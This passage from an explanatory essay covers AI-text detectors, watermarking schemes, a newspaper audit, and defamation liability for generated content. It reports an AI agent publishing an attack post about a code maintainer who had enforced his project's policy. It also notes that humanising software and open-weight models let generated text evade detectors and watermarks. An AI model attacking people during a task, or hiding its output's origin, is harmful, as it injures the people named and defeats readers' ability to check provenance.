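The 2025 figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the texts they were testing. Epoch AI used the detectors' default verdicts. Pangram and GPTZero made no false accusations in its test, but they could still make some, since a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 495. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives a more precise estimate for Pangram from a larger test, in which a newer version flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before language models were in wide use. That version caught only about 71% of generated text in languages other than English.

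Raising a detector's threshold reduces false accusations but lets more generated text through. Jabarian and Imas suggest deciding first how many false positives are tolerable, then setting the threshold to match. With false positives limited to 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of the four detectors that still caught nearly all the generated text.

These tests compare text written entirely by people with text written entirely by models, but many real articles involve both. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve the prose of 642 abstracts from published papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions of those abstracts and GPTZero 38%, although people had done all the research and written the first version.

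The NeurIPS organisers got a more reassuring result with ten older papers, where Pangram did not flag proofreading or light copyediting by a model. The difference is probably due to the instructions, because Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose, which is a much heavier edit. A reporter who asks a chatbot to "make this read better" may therefore get the same result from the detector as one who had it write the whole article.

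Karr and colleagues also found that software sold to disguise generated text almost always defeated both detectors, though Pangram had resisted a different program in Jabarian and Imas's test. Someone who orders a hit piece and wants to hide its origin is therefore more likely to escape detection than an honest writer who had a model tidy her draft and saw no reason to conceal it.

### How a watermark works

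A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer of a language model places in its text through the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2023. Before the model writes each word, software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a favoured set and the rest, in a way that looks random. It then makes the favoured words somewhat likelier. Readers don't notice, because both sets contain suitable words and the sets change at every step. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the sets and count how many of the article's words were favoured ones. The test is

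z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words, g is the number that fall in the favoured set, and γ is the share of the vocabulary in that set. A person who has never heard of the key will hit the favoured set about γT times by luck, and z measures how far the article exceeds that. For 200 words, 130 of them favoured, with the vocabulary split in half,

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

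Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written texts would score that high by chance.

The same formula shows why short and edited texts are hard to test. A 20-word caption with the same proportion of favoured words, 13 out of 20, has a z of only 1.3, and more than a tenth of unwatermarked captions would score at least that high. If an editor rewrites half of the 200-word article, the model's half contributes about 65 favoured words and the editor's half about 50, for a total of 115 and a z of 2.1. About one in fifty human-written texts would reach that score.

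### Claude's watermark and SynthID

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its future models would watermark their text to comply with EU rules on marking generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and that the idea dates back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

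This method replaces the random number that normally settles a model's choice between words with one calculated from the key and the last few words. For example, the model might consider "overcast" and "grey" about equally good after "The weather today was cold and". The method does not favour any set of words, so over many texts each word appears as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices in a particular text match. Anthropic compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice, so the moves look random but anyone who knows pi can recognise them.

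Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini models and found no significant difference between their ratings and those for unwatermarked answers. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity to plant clues in the text. His objection applies more strongly to the favoured-set method, which makes some words more likely than the model would otherwise make them, than to Claude's method, where chance would have decided between "overcast" and "grey" even without a watermark.

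The watermark can be embedded only where Claude has a choice of words, and news offers fewer such choices than most writing. For example, once Claude has written that Isaac Newton's most famous work was called "Principia", only "Mathematica" can follow. A council report full of names, vote counts and quotations will therefore carry a weaker signal than an opinion column of the same length. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human-written article, the result may contain too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected.

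Translation can make watermark detection misleading. When Claude translates a person's article, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though a human did the reporting. The watermark may well disappear from an article Claude wrote if another program translates it.

Each company has its own watermark key, so a test for Claude's watermark can't show whether ChatGPT wrote an article. For now, only approved organisations, including regulators, news media and fact-checkers, can run the test, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The target of a hit piece would have to persuade one of them to check the article.

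The largest gap in watermarking is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs such a model controls the software that picks each word and can leave the watermark out. The Russian network CopyCop was running its own copies of open models in 2025, so commercial companies' watermarks would not appear in the articles those models wrote.

### Signed records and drafts

Files can carry stronger evidence of their origin than text can. When Claude produces an image, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a note in the file recording that Claude made or processed it. The note follows an open standard called C2PA, which camera manufacturers also use. Anthropic signs the note with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. Forging a note would require the private key, so its presence is strong evidence that Claude made or processed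 the image. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove the note, so its absence doesn't prove that Claude wasn't involved.

An article copied into a web page has no such note, so credentials help mainly with pictures, such as the portrait beside an invented byline.

Writers can keep records of how they wrote a piece. NeurIPS rejected 178 papers largely because of their Pangram scores. For another 123, it let authors defend themselves with an online document showing earlier versions. They had to identify a draft from before any use of AI and show that the AI's edits added no substance. A reporter could offer an editor the same kind of history, along with notes and recordings. A determined cheat could fake some of this, but it would take a lot of work.

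### Readers who use language models often

Some people can detect AI-written articles about as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people two dollars an article to judge whether a human or AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

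Four people who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the generated articles they saw and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. That is little better than chance, but they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The majority vote of five people who often used models for writing was wrong about one of 300 articles, a generated one. They did this without training, even when the researchers had the model paraphrase its articles or make them sound more human.

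Some of the five readers did poorly individually, which the vote result doesn't show. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch as generated. Another missed all 30 generated articles in the hardest batch. An editor who relies on one colleague, even one who seems good at spotting generated text, could get similar errors. The researchers also recruited four of the five readers because they resembled an earlier reader who had done well. The language models used in the study are now out of date.

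The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters repeat "says", while models use alternatives like "notes" and "explains". An accused writer can dispute reasons like these more easily than a detector's percentage score.

### Evidence from outside the text

In cases where the method is public, ordinary investigation has exposed more invented reporters than textual analysis has. An invoice in the wrong name exposed Margaux Blanchard, and publicly visible code showed how Acutus and AutoBait produced their articles. An image search can show that a reporter's portrait belongs to someone else, and a call to her supposed employer can show that no one there has heard of her.

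Such evidence can also help establish whether a reporter exists, which a detector can't do, though a call to the personnel department won't establish who wrote the text published under her name. Investigators can also wrongly conclude that a reporter is invented, because many real people have left little trace online and some reporters have good reasons to hide.

### The audit of American newspapers

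In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues used Pangram to classify 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as generated and another 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%. In mixed articles, it classed some segments as generated and others as human.

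| Articles | Share flagged as generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Papers with a print circulation over 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| From Maryland, among the highest states | 16.5% |
| From New Hampshire, among the lowest | 2.9% |

Weather reports had the highest scores of any subject, averaging 27.7%, followed by science and technology. Crime stories scored about 5%. Rates also varied by owner, and were above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media but below 1% at Hearst. The figure for small papers is partly due to a minority of them. Half had less than 3% of their articles flagged, while some had nearly all of them flagged.

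The researchers separately examined 44,803 opinion articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The share flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 the share was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for other articles in the same papers. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives, and regular columnists were almost never flagged.

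Newspapers and reporters rarely disclosed any use of AI. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven mentioned AI. They found no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. They also checked earlier work by ten reporters whose articles Pangram had flagged repeatedly. Pangram flagged almost nothing the reporters wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but 40% of what they published in 2025. None of the ten disclosed using AI, and none of those the researchers emailed replied.

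Requarth points out in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that four of the study's authors worked for Pangram, which sells its detector to publishers. This is a conflict of interest, but the researchers tested their result in two ways. Pangram flagged only five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, which are very unlikely to contain generated text. The researchers also ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the news articles. Its labels matched Pangram's for 98% of the articles Pangram had labeled human-written, but only 78% of those Pangram had labeled generated.

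An overall estimate can survive quite a few false positives. The true share of generated articles is roughly

(share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true share is 9.5%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would still be 8.6%. "About 9%" is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of articles that a model wrote or substantially reworded, but it combines the two groups without showing the size of each.

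### Why a flag can be wrong half the time

Estimates for individual articles are much more fragile. The chance that a flag is right depends on the detector and also on how common generated articles are among those tested, known as the base rate. Take a detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, and give it 10,000 articles:

| | If 9% are generated | If 1% are generated |
|---|---|---|
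| Generated articles | 900 | 100 |
| Generated articles flagged | 855 | 95 |
| Human-written articles | 9,100 | 9,900 |
| Human-written articles flagged | 91 | 99 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 855 ÷ 946 ≈ 90% | 95 ÷ 194 ≈ 49% |

Both columns use the same detector. The second column has so many human-written articles that even a 1% error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, not the chance that a flagged text is human-written. veryfineprint, the organiser of a romance book community, confuses the two in the post *Scanning for Pangram errors*, which cites Pangram's advertised false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and concludes that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. If 1% of the books scanned were generated and Pangram caught 95% of them, about 1 in 100 flags would be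 wrong, a hundred times as many as the post supposes.

Suppose a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags a freelancer's article. If one in a hundred articles from her group of contributors is generated, the chance that she cheated is 49%, though her editor may feel 99% sure. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 91%. But the editor rarely knows the base rate for the group, and the low error rates come from tests on purely human text, so they don't apply if she had a model smooth out her prose.

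Testing more of her articles adds less evidence than it seems to, because if her natural style resembles a model's, the detector may flag one article after another for that same reason. Her work from before November 2022 makes a better comparison. If the detector flags that too, her style is probably the cause. If it flags none of the old articles but most of the new ones, as with the ten reporters in the newspaper study, her style is a much less likely explanation.

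The editor can also ask the writer for notes, drafts or recordings. Suppose, for illustration, that cheats are ten times as likely as honest writers to be unable to produce any. If the writer can't, the odds that a model wrote the article rise from 95:99 to 950:99, and the probability from 49% to about 91%. If she sends a recording of the interview and six drafts, the probability drops sharply.

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false accusation, even with an excellent detector. Requarth cites a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who took Pangram's false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 at face value. At that rate, a student who submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work during a degree has a 5 to 10% chance of being falsely accused at least once. A busy reporter can file that many articles in a few years.

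### What a positive result shows

A reliable positive result means a language model probably generated much of the text. It doesn't show whether the article is false, whether anyone meant to do harm, or who paid for it.

An article's origin has some bearing on its accuracy. In the newspaper study, the researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as generated and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of them, compared with five of 100 classed as human-written. A flag is therefore a good reason to check an article's facts, but it doesn't prove the article false, since the researchers found no such claim in the other 59. An article classed as human-written may also contain generated text. The researchers describe a local news story with that label that quoted what looked like a generated statement, probably supplied to the reporter by her source.

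Intent is even harder to establish through detection. A detector would give MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh the same score whether or not the operator had asked for an attack. It would also give similar scores to a fabricated confession and an accurate profile that a reporter had polished with a chatbot.

Detection also doesn't show who sponsored an article. Pangram's results for Acutus gave Johnston no information about who the client was. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user or the organisation, so even a certain match would identify only the company whose model produced the text.

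Proof that an undisclosed article was generated is enough to show deception if the publisher promised not to run such articles, or if a freelancer signed a contract that forbids AI. It can also help show false authorship. At the Argonaut, a paper mentioned in the newspaper study, every article under its reporters' names tested as generated, and the researchers could find no details about any of the staff. Neither finding would have been enough alone. Without a promise or evidence like this, a flag may only mean that a real reporter used a tool her editor allows.

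### The cost of a false accusation

Sally McGraw had been a professional non-fiction writer for more than 20 years when a prospective client told her that several AI detectors had flagged her writing sample. She told NPR that she had written every word. The client hired someone else, citing experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the work because of the flags. She now avoids dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas to make her prose look more human.

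The newspaper study's database publicly listed opinion articles by three Wall Street Journal contributors as generated or mixed. James Taranto, an editor at the Journal, ran the articles through Pangram's website again. Requarth recounts that one came back as entirely human, one changed from generated to mixed, and one changed from mixed to generated. Pangram had updated its software between the two tests, which may explain some of the changes. One writer told Taranto that he didn't use AI at all, another said he used it only to check grammar, and the third said she had sometimes pasted in text that AI had edited.

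The researchers said that they were reporting overall trends and accusing nobody. Requarth doubts that this is consistent with a searchable database of named authors, or with Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, posting results about individual journalists on social media. Spero co-wrote a 2024 technical report that strongly discouraged using the detector as the only evidence of cheating. Requarth originally argued that detectors were suitable only for studying large groups. He withdrew that claim in April 2026 after talking to independent researchers, and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully generated text.

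Accusing a named reporter of passing off a machine's work as her own is a factual claim. If it is wrong, it can damage her much as an invented quotation would, partly because it looks precise and few readers can check it. A real reporter's career is at risk, whereas someone using an invented byline can replace it in minutes. People writing in a second language may be especially exposed to such accusations, because they have more reason to ask a model for help with their English.

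The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, has compared the atmosphere around detectors to a witch hunt. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, had to stop accepting stories for a time in 2023 because of generated submissions. He thinks detectors could help editors who check the results, but that editors should reject a suspicious story without accusing the writer. That works for a magazine that hasn't yet published the story, but a newspaper that has already printed a suspect article owes its readers an explanation and has to decide how much it can safely say about the person who wrote it.

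## Who is liable when a generated article defames someone

A language model is not a legal person, so someone defamed by an article it generated has to sue a person or company that built the model, ran it or published the article. In the United States, the victim has to prove that this defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault in doing so and caused them harm.

Only a handful of reported cases have alleged defamation by AI, and most have settled or are still in progress, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The best-known cases concern chatbot answers and search summaries. Someone who publishes a generated article is often in a weaker legal position than a chatbot company, because the article's readers get no warning that the text may be made up.

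### Fault when a program chose the words

News organisations faced the question of who is at fault for a defamatory automated story before language models. In *Libel by Algorithm?* (2019), Seth Lewis, Amy Kristin Sanders and Casey Carmody warned that automated news stories could be libellous and that fault would be complicated to determine. They also doubted that news organisations could use the defences that had worked for Google. A search engine mostly points to other people's pages, whereas a newspaper publishes its program's stories as its own.

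When a program writes a defamatory article, any carelessness or dishonesty is that of the people who use it. Suppose a court database has a witness's name in the wrong field, and a newspaper's template story reports that she stood trial for theft. Nobody at the paper wrote that about her, but people there chose the database and decided to publish the stories unread. If the paper knew that these records often mixed up names, a jury could find it negligent for not checking them. If the records had been reliable for years, the paper probably wasn't negligent, and most US states also protect fair and accurate reports of official records.

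Anyone who knows the technology can foresee that a language model will sometimes invent an accusation, though not which one. Much of the legal argument is over whether that general knowledge is enough to establish fault.

### What generated text changes in each element

Falsity is usually easy to prove when a model has made up a lawsuit or a conviction, because there is no record of it. Whether readers would take the statement as fact depends on where they find it. The law firm Crowell suggested that AI companies could argue that no reasonable person takes generated text as fact, since standard guidance tells users to verify it. A news site that presents its articles as reporting can hardly make the same argument.

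The statement must also be about the plaintiff, and models can attach true facts to the wrong person. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a summary by Microsoft's Bing search engine merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, joining their biographies with the word "however". The educator sued in 2023, but the court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024, so it may never produce a published ruling.

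A model might also invent a wrongdoer who shares a real person's name. In the English case *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a barrister named Artemus Jones successfully sued a newspaper over a sketch about the misbehaviour of a supposedly fictional churchwarden with the same name. In the United States, a plaintiff like Jones would now also have to prove fault, for example by showing that a careful editor would have checked the name.

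In defamation law, a statement counts as published once one person other than the victim has read it. A chatbot's answer to a single user can therefore count as publication if the company is legally the speaker, the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026). People who repeat a defamatory statement can be liable too, so an outlet can't defend itself by pointing out that ChatGPT made the accusation first.

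The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private individual generally has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the rulings that followed it, officials and other public figures have had to prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the statement's truth, which someone who never read the article may not have had.

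Harm is the hardest element for many ordinary victims to prove, because they may not know how an article has hurt them. Courts can sometimes presume damage to reputation, but when the subject is of public concern, even a private plaintiff must prove actual malice to get that presumption. A plaintiff who can't do so must prove actual injury.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT described a complaint accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. The accusation was false, and Walters had no part in the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Gwinnett County, Georgia. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling without a trial that the evidence could not support a verdict for Walters.

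The court had three independent grounds for its decision, according to Inforrm, a British media law blog. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before. He also had the real complaint to compare with the summary, and within about ninety minutes he concluded that the summary was untrue.

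The court also ruled that Walters, whom it treated as a public figure, had failed to show even negligence by OpenAI. It held that releasing software that can hallucinate was not enough to prove negligence, and an expert had described the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations. There was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of this particular answer.

Walters testified that he had suffered no actual harm. Only he, Riehl and the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, had seen the accusation, and all three knew it was false, according to California Insider's *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation*. The court also ruled out presumed and punitive damages.

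These grounds would apply differently to a published article. If Riehl had put the summary in a news story, his readers would not have seen ChatGPT's warnings or had a copy of the complaint, so the first ground would probably have failed. Walters could have shown the missing harm if listeners had stopped trusting him. Riehl and his outlet would have been the obvious defendants, and how carefully they checked the story would have mattered more than how carefully OpenAI built ChatGPT.

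The ruling on fault is more useful to other AI companies, but it comes from a trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere. It also does not settle whether a company is at fault when it has received repeated complaints about the same falsehood, or when users don't know that the system makes things up.

### The suits against Meta and Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said he was in Tennessee that day. Fortune reported that he was seeking more than $5 million. He alleged that he had warned Meta repeatedly, so a ruling might have clarified how much a warning matters to liability, but the two sides settled that August. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

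Robert Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. He alleges that its chatbots invented accusations of sexual assault against him, along with a criminal record and court documents. Google responded that he had identified no audience that relied on the answers and that its tools warned users about mistakes. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), an opinion dated 24 July.

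At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed him. Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left most of the new questions about AI for later. But Google's warnings did not get the case dismissed at the outset, and Google now faces a demand for its internal documents.

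Starbuck argues for actual malice partly on the ground that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model. He says the chatbot's own answers included this claim. Adams thought it too early to rule out that the chatbot could understand its own programming, and wrote that "in the absence of any discovery, the court will not disregard the theory", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Discovery is the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence. Calvert (2026) also singles out this "sensational" theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

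The chatbot's confession is weak evidence of bias at Google. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, but it had calculated the sum differently. A model asked whether its makers are biased against someone may likewise give a plausible answer that isn't based on any information about them. Emails between Google's engineers would be much better evidence, as would a record of how the company handled the several complaints Starbuck says he made over two years.

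Complaints often arrive too late to prove fault, because courts normally judge what a publisher knew when it published. If a newspaper prints a false story on Monday and the victim calls on Tuesday, the call doesn't show that the paper knew on Monday that the story was false. But a chatbot may repeat the falsehood on Wednesday, after the company has heard from the victim.

James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois could test whether a company is liable for defamatory statements its AI generates. Keene, whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that the AI Overviews in Google's search results described him as serving a life sentence. The error may have come from confusing him with the suspected killer whose confession he went to prison to obtain. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation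 Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, adds statements from that summer, long after he says he told Google about the problem. Google could argue that knowing about one false answer doesn't mean knowing what the model will write next, but that argument weakens each time the same answer reappears.

In January, Google told a federal judge in Illinois, apparently in the same case, that its disclaimers mean ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This position is difficult to defend because Google puts the summaries at the top of its search results, where people look up facts.

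Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm than most plaintiffs. An AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and cited sources that did not support the claim. Wolf River alleges that customers then cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it is seeking at least $110 million. A federal court returned the case to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026, and there is no reported decision on the merits.

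| Case | What the AI product allegedly told users | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | He had embezzled from a foundation | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | He had joined the Capitol attack | Settled in August 2025 |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | The state had sued the company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | He had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
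| *Keene v. Google* | He was serving a life sentence | Part may proceed; amended in October 2026 |

*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) reported on 20 November that a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case is also testing how the law treats AI-generated content. Whether a human is to blame is an especially important question for articles, because somebody usually decided to publish them or set up the system that published them.

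### Whom the victim can sue

The person who used the model is usually the best person to sue. A writer who prompts a model, reads its accusation and posts it is an ordinary publisher. Quinn Emanuel points out that fault may be easier to prove against such users than in older cases, because the prompts and answers are a record of what they knew. If a writer asked for "something damaging about the treasurer, true or not", few juries would need much more evidence of fault. A client who ordered the article can also be liable, but only if the victim can connect the client to it. Nobody has publicly done so in the Acutus affair.

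A news outlet is liable for the defamatory articles it publishes, including those by freelancers, if it was at fault. An editor who prints a quotation from ChatGPT without checking it would now struggle to show reasonable care. An outlet fooled by a convincing impostor has a better defence, particularly if it checked the writer's identity and called the people in the story.

The developer is further removed from publication than the user, who chose to publish the model's sentence, often after ignoring a warning to verify it. A victim may still want to sue the developer because it has more money and is easier to find. Under the reasoning in *Walters*, the victim would need evidence of more specific carelessness than selling a product that makes mistakes.

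Hosting companies and aggregators distribute articles that others wrote. Under traditional US rules, a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. A federal law gives websites more protection than this.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a website or one of its users as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible for creating or developing information, even in part, counts as its provider. If a reader posts a false accusation in the comments under a news story, the victim can sue the reader but not the newspaper. The newspaper remains liable for its own stories, whether a reporter or a program wrote them.

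AI companies could argue that generated text is also other people's information. A model learns from text others wrote and answers prompts others supply, so its output might resemble the excerpts a search engine displays. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cites *Goddard v. Google* (2009), in which a federal court protected a Google tool that suggested search keywords to advertisers. The court considered the tool neutral because advertisers could accept or reject its suggestions. A practical argument is that a company facing a lawsuit over any false sentence among billions might stop its chatbot from answering questions about living people.

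The main argument against Section 230 protection is that a hallucination has no other author. Riehl didn't mention embezzlement by Walters in his request, and no document contained the accusation. If responsibility "in part" is enough, a company whose software composed the sentence seems to meet the test. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing in another case against Google that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230 for a similar reason. His remark wasn't a ruling, and Quinn Emanuel describes the question as unsettled. None of the three grounds in *Walters* involved Section 230.

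The argument against protection is stronger for claims the model invents than for claims it repeats. If an AI summary accurately repeats a newspaper's false report, the falsehood came from someone else. If a user dictates an accusation and asks the model only to correct the grammar, the accusation comes mainly from the user. Courts might therefore protect some of a system's outputs and not others, depending on where the falsehood originated.

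Section 230 also covers users, so denying its protection to AI developers could end up shielding people who republish defamatory output. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court protected a woman who had reposted another person's article online. If OpenAI counts as the provider of a false accusation, someone who copies it onto a website might claim the same protection. The operator of an AI agent would have a weaker claim, because the operator chose the model, wrote its instructions and gave it somewhere to publish. A court could reasonably find the operator at least partly responsible for developing the text.

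### England, Ireland and Germany

English law is harder on publishers. The claimant doesn't have to prove fault, and a defendant who says the statement is true has to prove it. A defendant can rely on a public interest defence if the article was on a matter of public interest and they reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Someone who let a program publish an article unread would struggle to show that they held such a belief.

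An English claimant, however, must show serious harm to their reputation. Walters would probably have failed this test, since the one journalist who received the accusation did not believe it. English claimants also have only one year to sue, compared with two in Florida, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). When the post appeared in November 2025, no UK court had decided a libel claim over AI-generated content. According to Inforrm, it is unresolved who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement.

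Irish law does not require proof of fault either. In Dave Fanning's suit over the misused photograph, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary argues that it is only an intermediary. European Union rules protect a company that merely hosts other people's content until it knows the content is unlawful and fails to act. In the United States, Section 230 would give the subsidiary a stronger defence, because another company supplied the article.

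A Munich court has ruled against Google over a false AI Overview. Two publishing companies sued in 2026 after the summary linked them to fraudulent schemes. They had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the summary, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals. Google argued that it was not responsible for the content. The court disagreed, noting that the summary contained statements found nowhere in the search results, and issued a temporary injunction against repeating them. This kind of injunction does not decide whether victims should receive damages.

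### Applying the rules to the post about Scott Shambaugh

If Shambaugh sued the operator of MJ Rathbun in the United States, and the operator had in fact neither ordered nor read the attack, Shambaugh could still easily prove identification and publication. The post's title named him. The operator gave the agent a blog and told it to post often, so a court would probably treat the software as the operator's instrument, much as it would a scheduled mailing.

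Shambaugh would have the most trouble identifying a false statement of fact. The post's main charges, insecurity and prejudice, were judgments about his motives, and it presented his supposed thoughts as speculation. He could rely on *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), in which the Supreme Court explained that an opinion can still imply a false fact if the writer bases it on incorrect or incomplete information. The post left out important facts about the task, but a court would probably still see most of it as an unfair argument about a dispute.

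The level of fault the victim would have to prove depends on whether he was a public figure. He was probably a private figure, so proving negligence would be enough. The operator could argue that the victim had entered a public debate about AI-written code, but he had only enforced his project's policy on one small task. He became widely known because of the attack, and in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Supreme Court held that people accused of defamation can't create their own defence by making the victim a public figure.

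Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that reading each post before publication costs the operator five minutes, worth $5, and that one post in 1,000 would do $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 a post, so not reading them is negligent. If only one post in 10,000 does that damage, the expected loss is $2, and the operator could argue that reading everything is too much to ask. But the agent could hold back only the posts that name a person. If those are one in twenty, the cost falls to 25 cents a post on average, and leaving out even that precaution is negligent.

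These numbers are invented, and a jury would think less formally. It would hear that the operator told the agent not to ask before responding, gave it a combative personality and let it publish about strangers without review. Those choices would make a reasonable case for negligence. The operator's best defence would be that agents of this kind had rarely attacked anyone before, so the danger was hard to foresee. Later operators will find that harder to argue, partly because this case received so much attention.

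If the court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, the operator would probably win. An operator who never saw the post couldn't have known it was false or had serious doubts about it. In US courts, failing to investigate generally isn't reckless by itself, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. The operator's lack of interest in the agent's posts, which supports a finding of negligence, would therefore help defeat a claim of actual malice.

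Shambaugh would also need to show harm. His worry that an employer's software might find the post is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any employer's software has found it. He could point to the hostile comments, and US law recognises distress and damaged standing, as well as lost income, as actual injury.

His claim would therefore probably fail because of what the post said, just as it would against a human blogger. If the agent had written that he took bribes to reject code, that would have been a clear false statement of fact, and his case against the operator would have been much stronger.

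### Whether there is an accountability gap

Some people think victims of defamatory generated text have no one to hold responsible. The operator can say that the model chose the words, the developer can say that it didn't know what the model would write, and the host can invoke Section 230. Each defense may be legally sound, even though the victim has lost a job or a customer because of a falsehood. *Redefining Defamation*, an undergraduate law review article, concludes from *Walters* and *Battle* that courts need new standards of fault to protect victims and give developers a reason to correct errors.

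Others expect existing law to be adequate. Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI does little to change how plaintiffs prove defamation, and considers the responsibility of users as well as of a system's creators. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) also predicts that courts will continue to adapt the old rules. This seems right when an article defames a private individual, because someone arranged for the article to appear, and courts can use negligence law to ask whether that person took reasonable care. Courts have long applied negligence law to people whose dogs or machinery caused harm they didn't intend.

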